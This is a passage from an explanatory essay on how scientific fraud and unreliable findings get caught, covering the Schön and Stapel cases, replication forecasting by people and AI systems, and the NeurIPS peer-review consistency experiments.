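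Some of these checks required a specialist, who could see, for example, that a material became superconducting too abruptly for such a thin layer. But the check that started the inquiry was comparing two graphs, which requires little knowledge of physics. Paul McEuen of Cornell University, who helped raise the alarm, had found reused curves and was shocked to learn that Schön had also made up data.

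### Stapel's questionnaires

Diederik Stapel was a prominent Dutch social psychologist and a dean at Tilburg University. Three universities where he had worked set up committees to investigate him. Levelt, Drenth and Noort (2012) describe his usual method in *Falende wetenschap* (published in English as *Flawed science*). He and a colleague, often a PhD student, designed an experiment in detail. The colleague prepared the questionnaires and often a table of the results they expected. Stapel put the materials in his car, supposedly to take them to schools, and dumped them in a container. He then invented the answers at his computer, using a blank questionnaire. A few weeks later the colleague received a data file that largely confirmed the predictions and could start writing the paper.

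In a letter the following year, Levelt (2013) and the other two chairs counted 55 fraudulent papers among Stapel's 137 publications, and serious evidence of fraud in another ten. The publications had 70 co-authors and many reviewers, mostly at leading journals, and 18 committees had examined his students' theses. The chairs wrote that no suspicion of fraud arose, although their own inquiry had found a few colleagues with doubts. The earliest paper with proven fraud dates from 2004, and strong signs of fraud appear in a paper from 1996. The fraud had gone on for at least seven years when three junior researchers reported Stapel in August 2011.

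Reviewers could have spotted some of Stapel's fraud from the papers alone. One paper gave averages identical to four decimal places in supposedly separate experiments. Many of the effects were implausibly large. Experiments in the field's leading journals explained 22% of the variation in participants' responses on average, while those in some of his papers explained 85% or 95%.

The committees concluded that editors and reviewers had disregarded basic scientific standards. The social psychologist Wolfgang Stroebe objected in *The Levelt critique of social psychology is "sloppy science"*, an opinion piece in Tilburg's university newspaper, Univers. He argued that fraud is so rare that reviewers do not consider it, and that each reviewer sees only isolated papers by a fraudster, who typically predicts plausible effects. The committees already knew that most of the research was fraudulent,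 so its flaws looked obvious in hindsight. This is a good defence of reviewers who missed patterns across several papers, but a weaker one of those who missed rows of identical averages in a single table.

### Bohannon's fake paper

Some journals accept far cruder fakes. For *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?* (2013), the journalist John Bohannon sent versions of an invented paper to 304 open-access journals, which were free to read and charged authors a fee. The paper claimed that a chemical from a lichen slowed the growth of cancer cells. Its main graph contradicted the claim it was supposed to support, which a reader with school chemistry could have noticed. When Bohannon published his results, 157 of the 255 journals that had reached a decision (62%) had accepted the paper.

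The test shows more about journals than about reviewers' ability. In about 60% of the decisions, Bohannon saw no sign that anyone had reviewed the paper. Only 36 of the 304 submissions drew comments on the paper's scientific problems, and editors accepted 16 of those anyway. He had taken many of the journals from a list of publishers suspected of collecting fees without doing proper reviews. Among journals that reached a decision, 82% of those from that list accepted the paper, compared with 45% of those from a respectable directory. Bohannon had no control group of subscription journals, so he could not show that open-access journals were worse.

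### What catches fraud

Three junior colleagues caught Stapel's fraud. They were less experienced than the reviewers who had passed his papers, but they could watch how he worked, and they watched for months until they had enough detail to show that something was wrong. This took courage, because they depended on the department where he was dean. Three other young researchers had already reported irregularities in his data, and two professors had noticed that the data looked too good to be true, but nobody had followed up.

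An outsider can find fraud by looking for duplicated images. Biologists often publish photographs of cells or of stained bands that show which proteins are present, and a fabricator may present one photograph as the result of two different experiments. *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications* (2016), by the microbiologist Elisabeth Bik and two colleagues, examined 20,621 papers from 40 journals and found problematic images in 3.8% of them. At least half of these showed signs of deliberate manipulation. Finding duplicates takes patience and a sharp eye for patterns, but much less knowledge of biology than running the experiments.

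Arithmetic can expose impossible results. If 20 people each give a whole-number answer, their average must be a multiple of 0.05, so a reported average of 3.47 cannot be right. Nick Brown and James Heathers (2017) named this check the GRIM test and tried it on recent psychology papers. Of the 71 papers they could check this way, 36 contained at least one impossible average. The checker only needs to multiply and divide, but cannot tell from an impossible average whether the cause was fraud or a typing error.

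Raw data reveal much more. Levelt and colleagues sorted Stapel's participants by their answers instead of by participant number, which brought copied rows together. They were also suspicious of files with no missing answers, because people who fill in paper questionnaires nearly always skip something. Such checks require some statistics and, above all, the power to demand the data. According to Science's *Dutch 'Lord of the Data' Forged Dozens of Studies* (2011), Stapel responded to requests for raw data with excuses, and sometimes with threats and insults.

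John Carlisle, an anaesthetist, screened clinical trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia*. In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (2021), he reported finding false data in 44% of the 153 trials for which he had each patient's records, but in only 2% of the 373 for which he did not. The comparison exaggerates the benefit of having the records, because he had asked for some of them when a trial already looked suspicious. Even so, the same reviewer could detect far more false data with the records than with the report alone.

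In the Stapel inquiry, the Tilburg committee had data for 38 of the 46 experimental papers it assessed, and it established fraud in 34 publications. The Amsterdam committee, which covered the start of his career, had no data for any of its 32 papers. It found strong signs of fraud in seven but could not prove it. Stapel may also have cheated less in those years, as he says.

Trying to build on a result takes the most skill, because the checker has to be able to do the experiment. A failed attempt is also hard to interpret. Salon (2002) reported that nobody had managed to repeat Schön's results despite many attempts, yet for a long time physicists thought he might just be better at the technique. Psychologists who failed to repeat Stapel's findings blamed their own lack of skill, and journals were not interested in failed replications. A reputation for exceptional ability thus protected both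 men from the test that should have exposed them. Honest findings also often fail to replicate, so one failure is weak evidence of fraud.

### Is fraud cheap to catch?

Several of these checks need far less expertise than the faked work appears to show. A reader can see that two graphs have the same noise without knowing how to make a superconductor. This supports the claim, from the debate over delegating research to AI, that investigators can catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. Inventing consistent data is hard because every number has to agree with the others and still look random, and Stapel, who filled in his files by hand, did it badly.

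But these are the cases that somebody caught, and they would not include a fraud without such mistakes. Martin Blume, editor-in-chief of the American Physical Society's journals, told Physics Today that his editors very seldom got hints of fabricated data, "although we don't know what's not being caught". Bik's survey avoids part of this problem because her team checked every paper in its sample instead of waiting for a tip-off. But it counts only duplicated images, so a fabricator who took a new photograph of the wrong cells would go undetected.

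Levelt and colleagues expected statistical detection to become harder as fraudsters began to use the simulation tools in standard statistics software. These tools can produce data with realistic noise and plausible relationships between the answers, which would defeat most of the checks that exposed Stapel's files. Simulating a data file still doesn't produce the completed questionnaires or the schools where the study supposedly took place. The committees therefore also recommended archiving the original materials and repeating more studies.

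### Paper mills and AI

Schön and Stapel each worked alone, but fraud is now also an industry. Paper mills sell ready-made papers, or a place on the list of authors, to researchers who need publications. Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing rapidly*, estimated that the number of suspected paper-mill articles was doubling every 1.5 years, while the number of all scientific papers doubled about every 15 years. Some journal editors may be part of the business, and training reviewers to find errors does not help if the editor wants the paper to pass. At *PLOS ONE*, 45 editors had handled 1.3% of all articles but 30% of those the journal later retracted.

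AI makes such papers easier to produce. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification*, argues that the expertise and time needed to write a plausible paper used to filter out much unreliable work. AI has weakened that filter without making it comparably easier to check whether a paper's claims are true. To show how far AI writing has come, Ma cites a manuscript by an automated research system, AI Scientist-v2, that scored above the average acceptance threshold at a workshop of the AI conference ICLR. That manuscript was not fraudulent, but a paper mill could use similar tools.

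Invented citations show that authors and reviewers often skip even very quick checks. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that makes software for detecting AI-written text, reported 100 citations to nonexistent work in 51 of the 4,841 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Anyone can look up a reference in seconds, yet several reviewers had passed each paper. The affected papers were only about 1% of the total, and a false reference does not make a paper's results false, but it suggests that no author or reviewer had checked that reference.

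AI checkers can be fooled too. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment at NeurIPS with an AI assistant that checked whether papers met the conference's requirements. The assistant improved compliance, but authors could pass its checks with made-up justifications. The paper argues that AI should run code and test evidence instead of imitating reviewers' opinions.

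They support this with a simple model in which researchers divide their effort between making their work true and making it look good. If reviewers verify a share *q* of papers, making work look good helps only with the remaining 1 − *q*. The less reviewers verify, the more researchers gain from working on appearances, and below some level of checking a purely self-interested researcher stops trying to get things right. The model has no penalty for being caught, so it understates the effect of rare checks. Schön and Stapel both lost their jobs, and that prospect presumably deters other researchers even if few frauds are discovered. A paper mill risks much less, because its customers' names are on the papers.

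## Who can tell which findings will replicate?

A finding can be wrong even if nobody cheated and the paper contains no error for a reviewer to find. Suppose psychologists give 30 people a word game and find that they are then more generous than 30 others who did not play. The players may have been more generous to begin with. Rereading the paper would not reveal that, but repeating the experiment with new people probably would.

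Replication with new data gives a ground truth that peer review lacks, because an editor can compare a reviewer's opinion only with other opinions. The result of a replication does not depend on what anyone thought of the paper, and nobody knows it in advance. Researchers can therefore ask people to predict the result and count how often they are right.

### What a replication can establish

A failed replication does not prove that the original finding was wrong. The new study can miss a real effect by chance, the team can make a mistake, or the study can differ from the original in some way that matters. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used Barack Obama as a stimulus. A team repeating it today could use Obama, the current president or the leader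 of the participants' own country, and the wrong choice might make a real effect disappear. A successful replication does not prove that the original was right either, because both studies can share a flaw, such as a questionnaire that measures the wrong thing.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as success. The most common test is whether the new result is statistically significant and in the same direction as the original. A result is significant if its p-value, the chance of getting a result at least that extreme when there is no real effect, is below 5%. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 tests to their replications, and between 28.6% and 74.8% of papers passed, depending on the test. Van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, found that one original study and one replication of typical size often contain too little information to judge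 confidently whether the replication succeeded.

Forecasters usually have to predict whether a replication's result will be statistically significant, so even someone who knew exactly which effects were real would get some forecasts wrong.

### How many findings replicate

In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, reported its attempts to repeat about a hundred studies from three leading psychology journals. The replication teams judged that about 39% of the results matched the originals, and 36% of the replications found a statistically significant effect.

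A much larger programme, SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), published its main results in April 2026. DARPA, the American military's research agency, funded it to find out whether people and machines could predict which findings would replicate. The Center for Open Science, a nonprofit, coordinated the replications. According to its *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 865 researchers took part, and they drew claims from 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in fields from economics to education.

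Tyner and colleagues report that 49% of the 164 papers they tested replicated. For another 40%, the replication found no significant effect, and for 10% it found a significant effect that contradicted the original pattern. The median correlation, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. A correlation of 0.25 means that one variable accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other, compared with 1% for a correlation of 0.10.

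The typical replication had a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one, so small samples do not explain most of the failures. The effects were bound to shrink somewhat, though, because the team replicated only positive results, and a study that happens to overestimate an effect is more likely to produce a positive result.

SCORE also tested whether findings depend on who analyses the data. Aczel and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, gave the data from each of 100 studies to at least five independent analysts, who chose their own methods. The analysts reached the original conclusion in 74% of the reanalyses, found no effect or could not tell in 24%, and found the opposite effect in 2%. Only 34% of the reanalyses produced nearly the same number as the original. A reviewer normally sees one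 analysis and can't tell how many others would have come out differently. Readers can't reanalyse most papers themselves, since the data were available for only 24% of the 600 papers that another SCORE team checked.

### Laypeople and researchers as forecasters

About half of these papers failed to replicate, although all had appeared in established journals. If people can predict which ones will replicate, they know something about the papers that peer review did not use.

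Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020), in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, asked 233 people without a doctorate in psychology, including online workers and first-year students, to predict whether 27 well-known findings would replicate. The participants were far less expert than the researchers whose work they judged. One group read only a short description of each study and was right 59% of the time, compared with 50% for coin tosses. The other group also learned how strong the statistical evidence was, with a note explaining, for example, that it qualified as moderate, and was right 67% of the time.

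The laypeople were too trusting. In the 2020 Social Science Space interview *What Does It Mean If the Public is Decent at Predicting Replication?*, Hoogeveen and Sarafoglou said that participants had expected about 75% of the findings to replicate, when the usual rate in such projects was 50% to 60%. The participants also had help, because someone had already read each paper, picked out its main claim and put it into plain language. A layperson with only the journal article would have had to do this alone.

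Researchers have more often made their forecasts through prediction markets, where they buy and sell contracts that pay out only if a finding replicates. If a contract pays one dollar, somebody who thinks the finding has a 70% chance of replicating should be willing to buy at any price below 70 cents. The final price is taken as the group's estimate of the probability, and a price of at least half the payout counts as a prediction of success. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four such projects, which covered 103 findings and recruited mainly academics. The markets predicted 73% of the outcomes correctly, compared with 66% for the average answers in a survey of the same people. The researchers were also overconfident, as the average price implied that 63% of the findings would replicate and only 49% did.

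The fairest comparison with laypeople uses the two projects from which Hoogeveen and colleagues took their findings. By Gordon's figures, the markets got 36 out of 45 right in those projects, or 80%. Researchers did clearly better than laypeople, but expertise may not be the only reason. A market combines many people's forecasts, which tends to cancel out individual errors, and its traders could read the original papers and the replication plans.

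### The two human methods in SCORE

SCORE ran its own market, Replication Markets, and a discussion-based project, repliCATS. In repliCATS, small groups considered each claim. Members gave their own estimates, then read and discussed one another's reasons and revised their estimates. The organisers combined the revised estimates mathematically.

Mody and colleagues report in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* that the markets and repliCATS both reached an AUC of 0.76, where guessing would score 0.5. The markets classified 73% of the findings correctly and repliCATS 68%.

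The Center for Open Science's news release gives success rates of 76% for repliCATS and 78% for Replication Markets. These are also shares of findings classified correctly, and the 76% matches the AUC only by coincidence. The release uses each method's best result, while Mody and colleagues' 73% and 68% are medians. The release also seems to have swapped the two figures, since results ranged from 68% to 76% for the markets and from 59% to 78% for repliCATS. The dataset *repliCATS-SCORE* includes 38 ways of combining individual forecasts, which presumably explains the ranges. The median is the better guide to how well a method would do next time, because nobody can know beforehand which way of combining forecasts will do best.

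The forecasts covered 3,000 papers, but Mody and colleagues could check them against only 37 replications. The difference between 73% and 68% is therefore two findings, and chance alone could easily move either figure by ten percentage points.

Accuracy was lower in another test. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) asked researchers to predict whether classic findings in social psychology and decision making would replicate. The market and the survey were both right about 18 of the 28, or 64%. Sixteen of the findings replicated, so predicting success every time would have been right 57% of the time.

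### Does experience help?

*Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) compared beginners with experienced judges on the same claims. The 88 beginners were undergraduates. The 98 experienced judges were mostly graduate students and researchers, and scored nearly twice as high on a quiz about statistics and research methods. Both groups used the repliCATS procedure to predict which claims would replicate, and the team later obtained 29 replications with large enough samples to check the predictions.

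After discussion, individual beginners classified 69% of the claims correctly and experienced participants 61%. When the team pooled the forecasts within each small group, the figures were 66% and 64%. A finer measure, based on how far each estimate was from the outcome, showed no significant difference by experience. Quiz scores didn't predict accuracy either.

The beginners' results are less impressive than they look. Nineteen of the 29 claims replicated, so someone who predicted success for every claim would have been right 66% of the time. The beginners were more optimistic than the experienced participants, which helps when most claims replicate but would have made them less accurate on SCORE's main sample, where half of the papers failed to replicate. The test also compared people by their experience of assessing research, not their knowledge of the subject. Neither group specialised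 in all the subjects of the preprints, so the test cannot show how much a specialist would add.

Specialists have done badly in some other tests. Marcoci and colleagues describe one in which researchers who had published an average of about 90 papers each predicted the results of replications of five mouse experiments in cancer biology. They were right about whether the effect would appear again in only 30% of cases. None of the five replicated, so the researchers probably went wrong mainly by trusting their field's published results too much.

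A simple formula did as well as any of the people in Marcoci's study. The organisers of a separate prediction market on the same claims used it to set starting prices from the original p-values alone. Those prices were correct for 76% of the claims, compared with 69% for the final prices after people had traded.

The p-value also predicts replication well in the older projects. Chandrashekar and colleagues cite Gordon's finding that 74% of results with an original p-value below 0.005 replicated, compared with 28% of significant results above it. Since about half of the 103 findings replicated, somebody who predicted that only those below 0.005 would replicate would have been right about 73% of the time, the same as the markets. Traders could see the p-values, so they may have used them in much the same way.

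### Scoring a probability

Counting correct classifications treats a forecast of 51% the same as one of 99%. The Brier score also takes confidence into account. For each finding, it takes the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the finding replicates and 0 if it does not, and squares it. The score is the average of these squares:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

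A perfect forecaster has a Brier score of 0, and lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives four findings probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and only the first two replicate. The squared errors are 0.1² = 0.01, 0.2² = 0.04, 0.6² = 0.36 and 0.3² = 0.09. The Brier score is their mean, 0.50/4 = 0.125. Most of it comes from the third finding, which the forecaster thought would probably replicate.

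Somebody who knows nothing can answer 0.5 every time. The error is then 0.5 whether or not the finding replicates, so the score, which is the error squared, is always 0.25. Any useful forecaster should score lower than that.

Overconfidence worsens a forecaster's score. A forecaster who is right about 73% of findings but always answers 0 or 1 has a squared error of 1 for each mistake, which gives an average score of 0.27. This is worse than the 0.25 they would get by answering 0.5 every time. If they instead gave the outcome they expected a probability of 0.73, they would score about 0.20. In Chandrashekar's test, the market scored 0.22 and the survey 0.24, only slightly better than answering 0.5 every time.

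### Machine forecasts

Early results with statistical models were promising. In *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019) trained models on earlier replication projects and tested them on a later one. The models classified 71% of the later project's findings correctly, with an AUC of 0.73, which was about as good as a prediction market of researchers.

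However, Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* that SCORE's three AI systems failed to distinguish claims that replicated from claims that did not. The developers had many human judgments to train on but few replications, so they designed the systems mainly to predict what human experts would think of a claim. The human forecasts were informative, with an AUC of 0.76, so systems that predicted them exactly would have been informative too. The systems apparently learned roughly how confident people tend to be, but not which claims deserve that confidence.

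A machine can also learn the wrong clues. *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers* (2023) examined a model that used the text of psychology papers to estimate how likely their findings were to replicate. It found that the model's predictions were related to writing style, which does not make a result true.

Combining people with machines may help. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) let people trade in the same markets as software agents trained on 402 past replications. On 30 new findings from six fields, the mixed markets mostly matched or beat the agents alone, though not in marketing or education. Each field had only five findings, so the differences between fields mean little.

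In its *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025), the Center for Open Science asked outside teams to forecast which research claims would replicate. Teams received each claim with details of the paper and, where available, the effect size and p-value. They could use any automated method, including language models, and train it on hundreds of earlier replications. The organisers then compared each team's best set of forecasts with the outcomes.

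| Round | Claims scored | Share that replicated | Teams that beat 0.25 | Replication rate of top-rated fifth minus bottom-rated fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 52% | 0 of 10 | 4 points |
| 2 | 130 | 55% | 15 of 15 | 45 points |
| 3 | 41 | 46% | 8 of 15 | 32 points |

In the first round, every team scored worse than it would have by answering 0.5 each time. The claims that teams rated highest were hardly more likely to replicate than those they rated lowest. These results are also a reason to be cautious about the p-value rule. The teams had p-values for many of the claims, and if the rule had worked as well here as on the 103 earlier findings, a very simple program could have scored about 0.20.

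The organisers released the first round's outcomes so that teams could train on them for the second. Predictions improved greatly. In the Center for Open Science's later comparison of all three rounds, about 78% of the findings in the top-rated fifth replicated, compared with 33% in the bottom-rated fifth. When the Center announced the second-round results, it also set a target for practical use, a score consistently below 0.20.

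In the third round the teams could still tell fairly well which claims would replicate, but many were overconfident. The Center for Open Science suggests several reasons. The teams may have expected the replication rate to stay the same, but it was about ten percentage points lower than in the second round. The first two rounds had used SCORE's replications, while the third used a separate project on health behaviour. The third round also had only 41 claims, so some of the decline in performance may be due to chance. If the change of project was the main cause, some of what the teams learned in the second round applied to SCORE's papers but not to research in general.

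SCORE began in 2019, so its systems are a poor guide to what current models can do. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) cites a *Nature* article from the same year in which Ashokkumar and colleagues report that large language models can predict the results of social science experiments. This task is closely related to predicting replication, since a model that can predict experimental results can be used to flag papers whose findings differ from its predictions.

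AI can also check findings directly. Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, had language models reanalyse the data from 180 published studies and compared the results with the original findings. They recommend that the models screen large numbers of papers and that experts make the final judgment. A reanalysis tests the work itself instead of how believable the claim sounds, but it cannot reveal that the original sample was a fluke.

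### Skill at judging research, or common sense?

Forecasters who had no part in these studies could predict, with some success, which peer-reviewed findings would replicate. This doesn't show that they were better judges than the reviewers. Reviewers had already rejected some of the weakest papers, which left the forecasters with the harder cases. Nobody had asked the reviewers to estimate the probability of replication, and an editor may knowingly publish a risky result because it would be important if true.

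It is also unclear what the forecasters were good at. Laypeople who read only a description could judge little beyond whether the claim sounded plausible, and they were right 59% of the time. Being told the strength of the evidence raised their accuracy by eight percentage points. People can use both clues without being able to tell a good experiment from a bad one. Researchers did better, which may be because some of them spotted weak methods, or just because they had a better sense of which effects are plausible in their field. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would need findings that were equally plausible and had similar p-values but differed in the quality of their methods.

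Judging findings by their plausibility works well when most surprising claims are false. One famous study reported that people became less religious after looking at a picture of Rodin's sculpture *The Thinker*. It did not replicate, and its authors later called it silly. Psychology journals had rewarded surprising results for years, so a sceptic with no training could do well by doubting them.

The same sceptic would fail to recognise a true discovery that sounds wrong. Suppose that researchers test 1,000 plausible ideas, half of them true, and 2,000 surprising ones, of which only 100 are true. Their studies detect a true effect 80% of the time and report an effect 5% of the time when there is none. They publish 425 plausible findings, 400 of them true, and 175 surprising ones, 80 of them true. A judge who accepts every plausible finding and rejects every surprising one is right about 495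 of the 600, or 83%, without looking at any of the studies, but rejects all 80 surprising findings that are true.

As the skill gap grows, an expert will more often know things that make a true result seem obvious to them but absurd to the judge. A high score on a mixture of ordinary findings is weak evidence of how well the judge would assess such results.

Hoogeveen and Sarafoglou recommend that when laypeople find an effect very unlikely, researchers should collect more evidence before claiming it, but should not drop the idea. If somebody repeated all 175 surprising studies in the example above, with the same chances of error, about 64 of the 80 true findings would pass again, along with only about five of the 95 false ones. The judge could then accept the surviving findings with some confidence, without needing to understand why any of them were true. This would require another 175 studies,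 run by people the judge can trust.

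## Can peer reviewers pick out the best papers?

Rejecting weak work and ranking strong work are different tasks, and a judge can be good at only one of them. The sceptic who rejects every surprising claim is an example, as are the AI judges that can tell weak systems from strong ones but cannot rank the strongest.

A reviewer can reject a weak paper after finding one serious fault, but choosing between two sound papers means deciding which is more original or important. That may depend on things nobody knows yet, such as whether other researchers will be able to build on the result. Bloom (2014), an editor at the BMJ, draws a similar distinction in *Peer review and gatekeeping*. She writes that checking a study's methods and conclusions takes specialists in its subject, while editors usually decide which studies are interesting or important enough to publish. Editors often ask the same specialists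 about both, which blurs the distinction.

### Two committees for the same papers

In 2014 the AI conference NeurIPS received 1,678 papers. Its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, divided the reviewers at random into two committees and had both judge about a tenth of the papers independently. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, give the decisions on the 166 papers that completed the process:

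| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%. Their average scores for each paper correlated at 0.55, so they agreed moderately about which papers were better. After Cortes and Lawrence corrected for some reviewers being harsher than others, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that a paper's other reviewers did not share.

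The two committees disagreed overall about as often as people had expected. Cortes had predicted 25% disagreement and Lawrence 20%, and the median guess in a public forecast was around 30%. But this level of disagreement meant that each committee had rejected about half of the papers the other accepted, which caused a stir.

NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021, when it received more than five times as many papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the two committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%.

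To interpret these figures, we need to know how often committees would disagree if they made their decisions at random. In 2021 the committees accepted 22.7% of the papers on average. If each had accepted papers by lottery at that rate, they would have disagreed whenever the first accepted a paper and the second rejected it, or the reverse:

chance disagreement = 2 × 0.227 × (1 − 0.227) ≈ 0.351

The real committees therefore disagreed 23.0% of the time, about a third less often than the 35.1% expected from two lotteries. For 2014, Beygelzimer and colleagues use an acceptance rate of 25%, at which two lotteries would disagree 37.5% of the time. The actual rate was 25.9%, also about a third lower, so reviewing does not seem to have become more random as the conference grew.

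In 2021, one committee rejected 51% of the papers that the other accepted, compared with the 77% expected if both had chosen at random. The experiments do not show that reviewers are better at recognising weak papers than strong ones. The committees agreed on 85% of rejections, but they would have agreed on 77% by chance because they rejected most papers.

The committees also chose the best papers for talks at the conference. One committee picked 29 of the 882 papers and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Random picks would have produced an overlap of about one. Disagreement, measured in the same way as for the other decisions, was only 8% lower than chance. This was the closest the experiment came to testing whether reviewers could rank strong work, though the numbers are small and the organisers also chose talks for their broad appeal.

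The committees sometimes split because a paper was borderline, not because either had made a mistake. When the organisers asked committee members about papers with split decisions, members described the paper as borderline, with no real disagreement, in 48% of the answers. In other cases, one committee had found an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work that the other had missed.

Agreement between committees doesn't prove that their decisions were right. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both accepted the papers with the most references.

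### Do better scores predict more citations?

Cortes and Lawrence used citations as a rough measure of quality, looking up how often other researchers had cited each paper seven years after the 2014 conference. They took the logarithm of the counts so that a few highly cited papers would not dominate. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between reviewers' scores and citations was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They concluded that the process was "good for identifying poor papers, but poor for identifying good papers".

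One objection is that accepted papers all have fairly high scores. Height matters a great deal in basketball, but among professionals, who are nearly all tall, it is a much weaker guide to who plays best. In the same way, a correlation shrinks when a study includes only part of the range. If selecting papers by score reduces the spread of scores to a fraction *u* of the original, a correlation of *r* becomes

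r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Suppose scores follow a bell curve and the conference accepted the top quarter. Then *u* is about 0.49 for the accepted papers and 0.73 for the rejected ones. The correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers implies correlations of about 0.30 among all submissions and 0.15 among accepted papers. The actual correlation among accepted papers was 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05. The narrower range of their scores therefore explains less than half of the gap between 0.22 and 0.05, but chance might account for the rest. This check is rough because the committees did not go strictly by score and nearly half of the rejected papers were never traced.

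The evidence that reviewers can spot poor papers but not good ones is therefore weaker than it looks. Whether or not that difference is real, the scores poorly predicted how often papers were cited, since a correlation of 0.30 accounts for only about 9% of the variation in citations.

Another objection is that citations are a poor measure of quality. Researchers may cite a paper because it offers a useful method, or because it is wrong and they want to correct it. Reviewers were also supposed to reward rigour as well as influence. NeurIPS separately asked them whether each paper might have a major impact, and their answers predicted citations slightly better, with a correlation of 0.16 among accepted papers. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers more confident and also attracts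 citations.

Committees do better when they choose a single winner. Many computer science conferences name a best paper before publication, when nobody can know how other researchers will receive it. *Peer-Selected “Best Papers”* (Wainer, Eckmann and Rocha, 2015) compared the winners at 29 conferences with other papers from the same year. A winner had more citations than a random other paper 72% of the time in one database and 78% in another, a measure that works like an AUC. In the first database, 51% of winners were in the top tenth of papers by citations, about five times what chance would produce.

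The award itself may attract readers, and therefore citations. Wainer and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing years and found no significant change, but this method could not detect a boost of the same size every year. Unless publicity explains most of the winners' lead, committees can recognise some outstanding papers, even though ordinary reviewers' scores are poor predictors of how the rest will do.

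### Famous rejections

The stories researchers tell about journals turning down great work are hand-picked, since people forget the thousands of rejected papers that deserved to be rejected. Some of these stories may not even involve a bad judgment. In 1937, *Nature* declined a letter from Hans Krebs about the citric acid cycle, a discovery for which he later shared a Nobel Prize. The journal told him that it already had enough letters for the next seven or eight weeks.

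Kyle Siler, a sociologist then at the University of Toronto, and two colleagues avoided this problem by following every manuscript in their sample, whatever became of it. According to Phys.org's *Peer review could reject breakthrough manuscripts, study shows* (2014), the sample was 1,008 manuscripts submitted in 2003 and 2004 to three leading medical journals, the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *BMJ* and *The Lancet*. The journals rejected 946, and other journals later published 757 of those.

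The journals generally seem to have chosen well. Rejected papers tended to get fewer citations than accepted ones, and papers that editors rejected at once tended to get fewer than those they sent to reviewers. Reviewers' scores also predicted citations among both accepted and rejected papers, unlike at NeurIPS. But the journals had rejected all of the 14 most cited papers, 12 of them without sending them to reviewers.

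This result is not evidence that journals are prejudiced against outstanding work. Statsguy's *Does peer review fail to spot outstanding research?*, a blog post on the study, points out that the journals accepted only 6.2% of the manuscripts. If they had chosen by lottery, the chance of rejecting all 14 would have been 0.938¹⁴, or about 41%. The researchers had also decided to look at the top 14 only after seeing the data.

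However, journals are supposed to do better than a lottery. Suppose they had been four times as likely to accept one of these papers as an average one, so that each had a 25% chance of acceptance. The probability of rejecting all 14 would then have been 0.75¹⁴, or about 2%. So the journals were probably not much good at recognising the papers that would become most cited.

The editors may not have been trying to pick the papers that would be cited most. Bloom says the BMJ's research editors instead look for studies that could change clinical practice and interest a broad readership. Reviewers never saw 12 of the 14 papers, so most of the missed papers reflect editors' choices rather than reviewers' judgment.

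In *Editorial and peer review dynamics at elite general science journals*, Zhang, LaBerge and colleagues (2026) examined 68,047 submissions to *Science* from 2015 to 2020. Editors sent only 17.4% of them to reviewers, often with quick advice from a board of outside scientists, so nobody knows what reviewers would have thought of the rest.

Citations also depend on where a paper appears, because more people read *The Lancet* than a specialist journal. This could explain why accepted papers get more citations than rejected ones. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, a study of journals in ecology, controlled for this by comparing rejected papers with others in the journal that eventually published them. On average, the rejected papers got 40% as many citations as that journal's median paper. Journal prestige can't explain this gap, so it is evidence that journals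 can screen out weaker work.

### Novel ideas and close experts

If reviewers do miss outstanding work, they may be put off by its novelty. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, using a real competition for research ideas about endocrine disease at an American medical school. They recruited 142 of the school's researchers, only some of whom worked on the disease. Each researcher scored 15 randomly assigned proposals, out of 150, from 1 to 10 for likely impact, which gave 2,130 scores in all. The researchers did not know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them.

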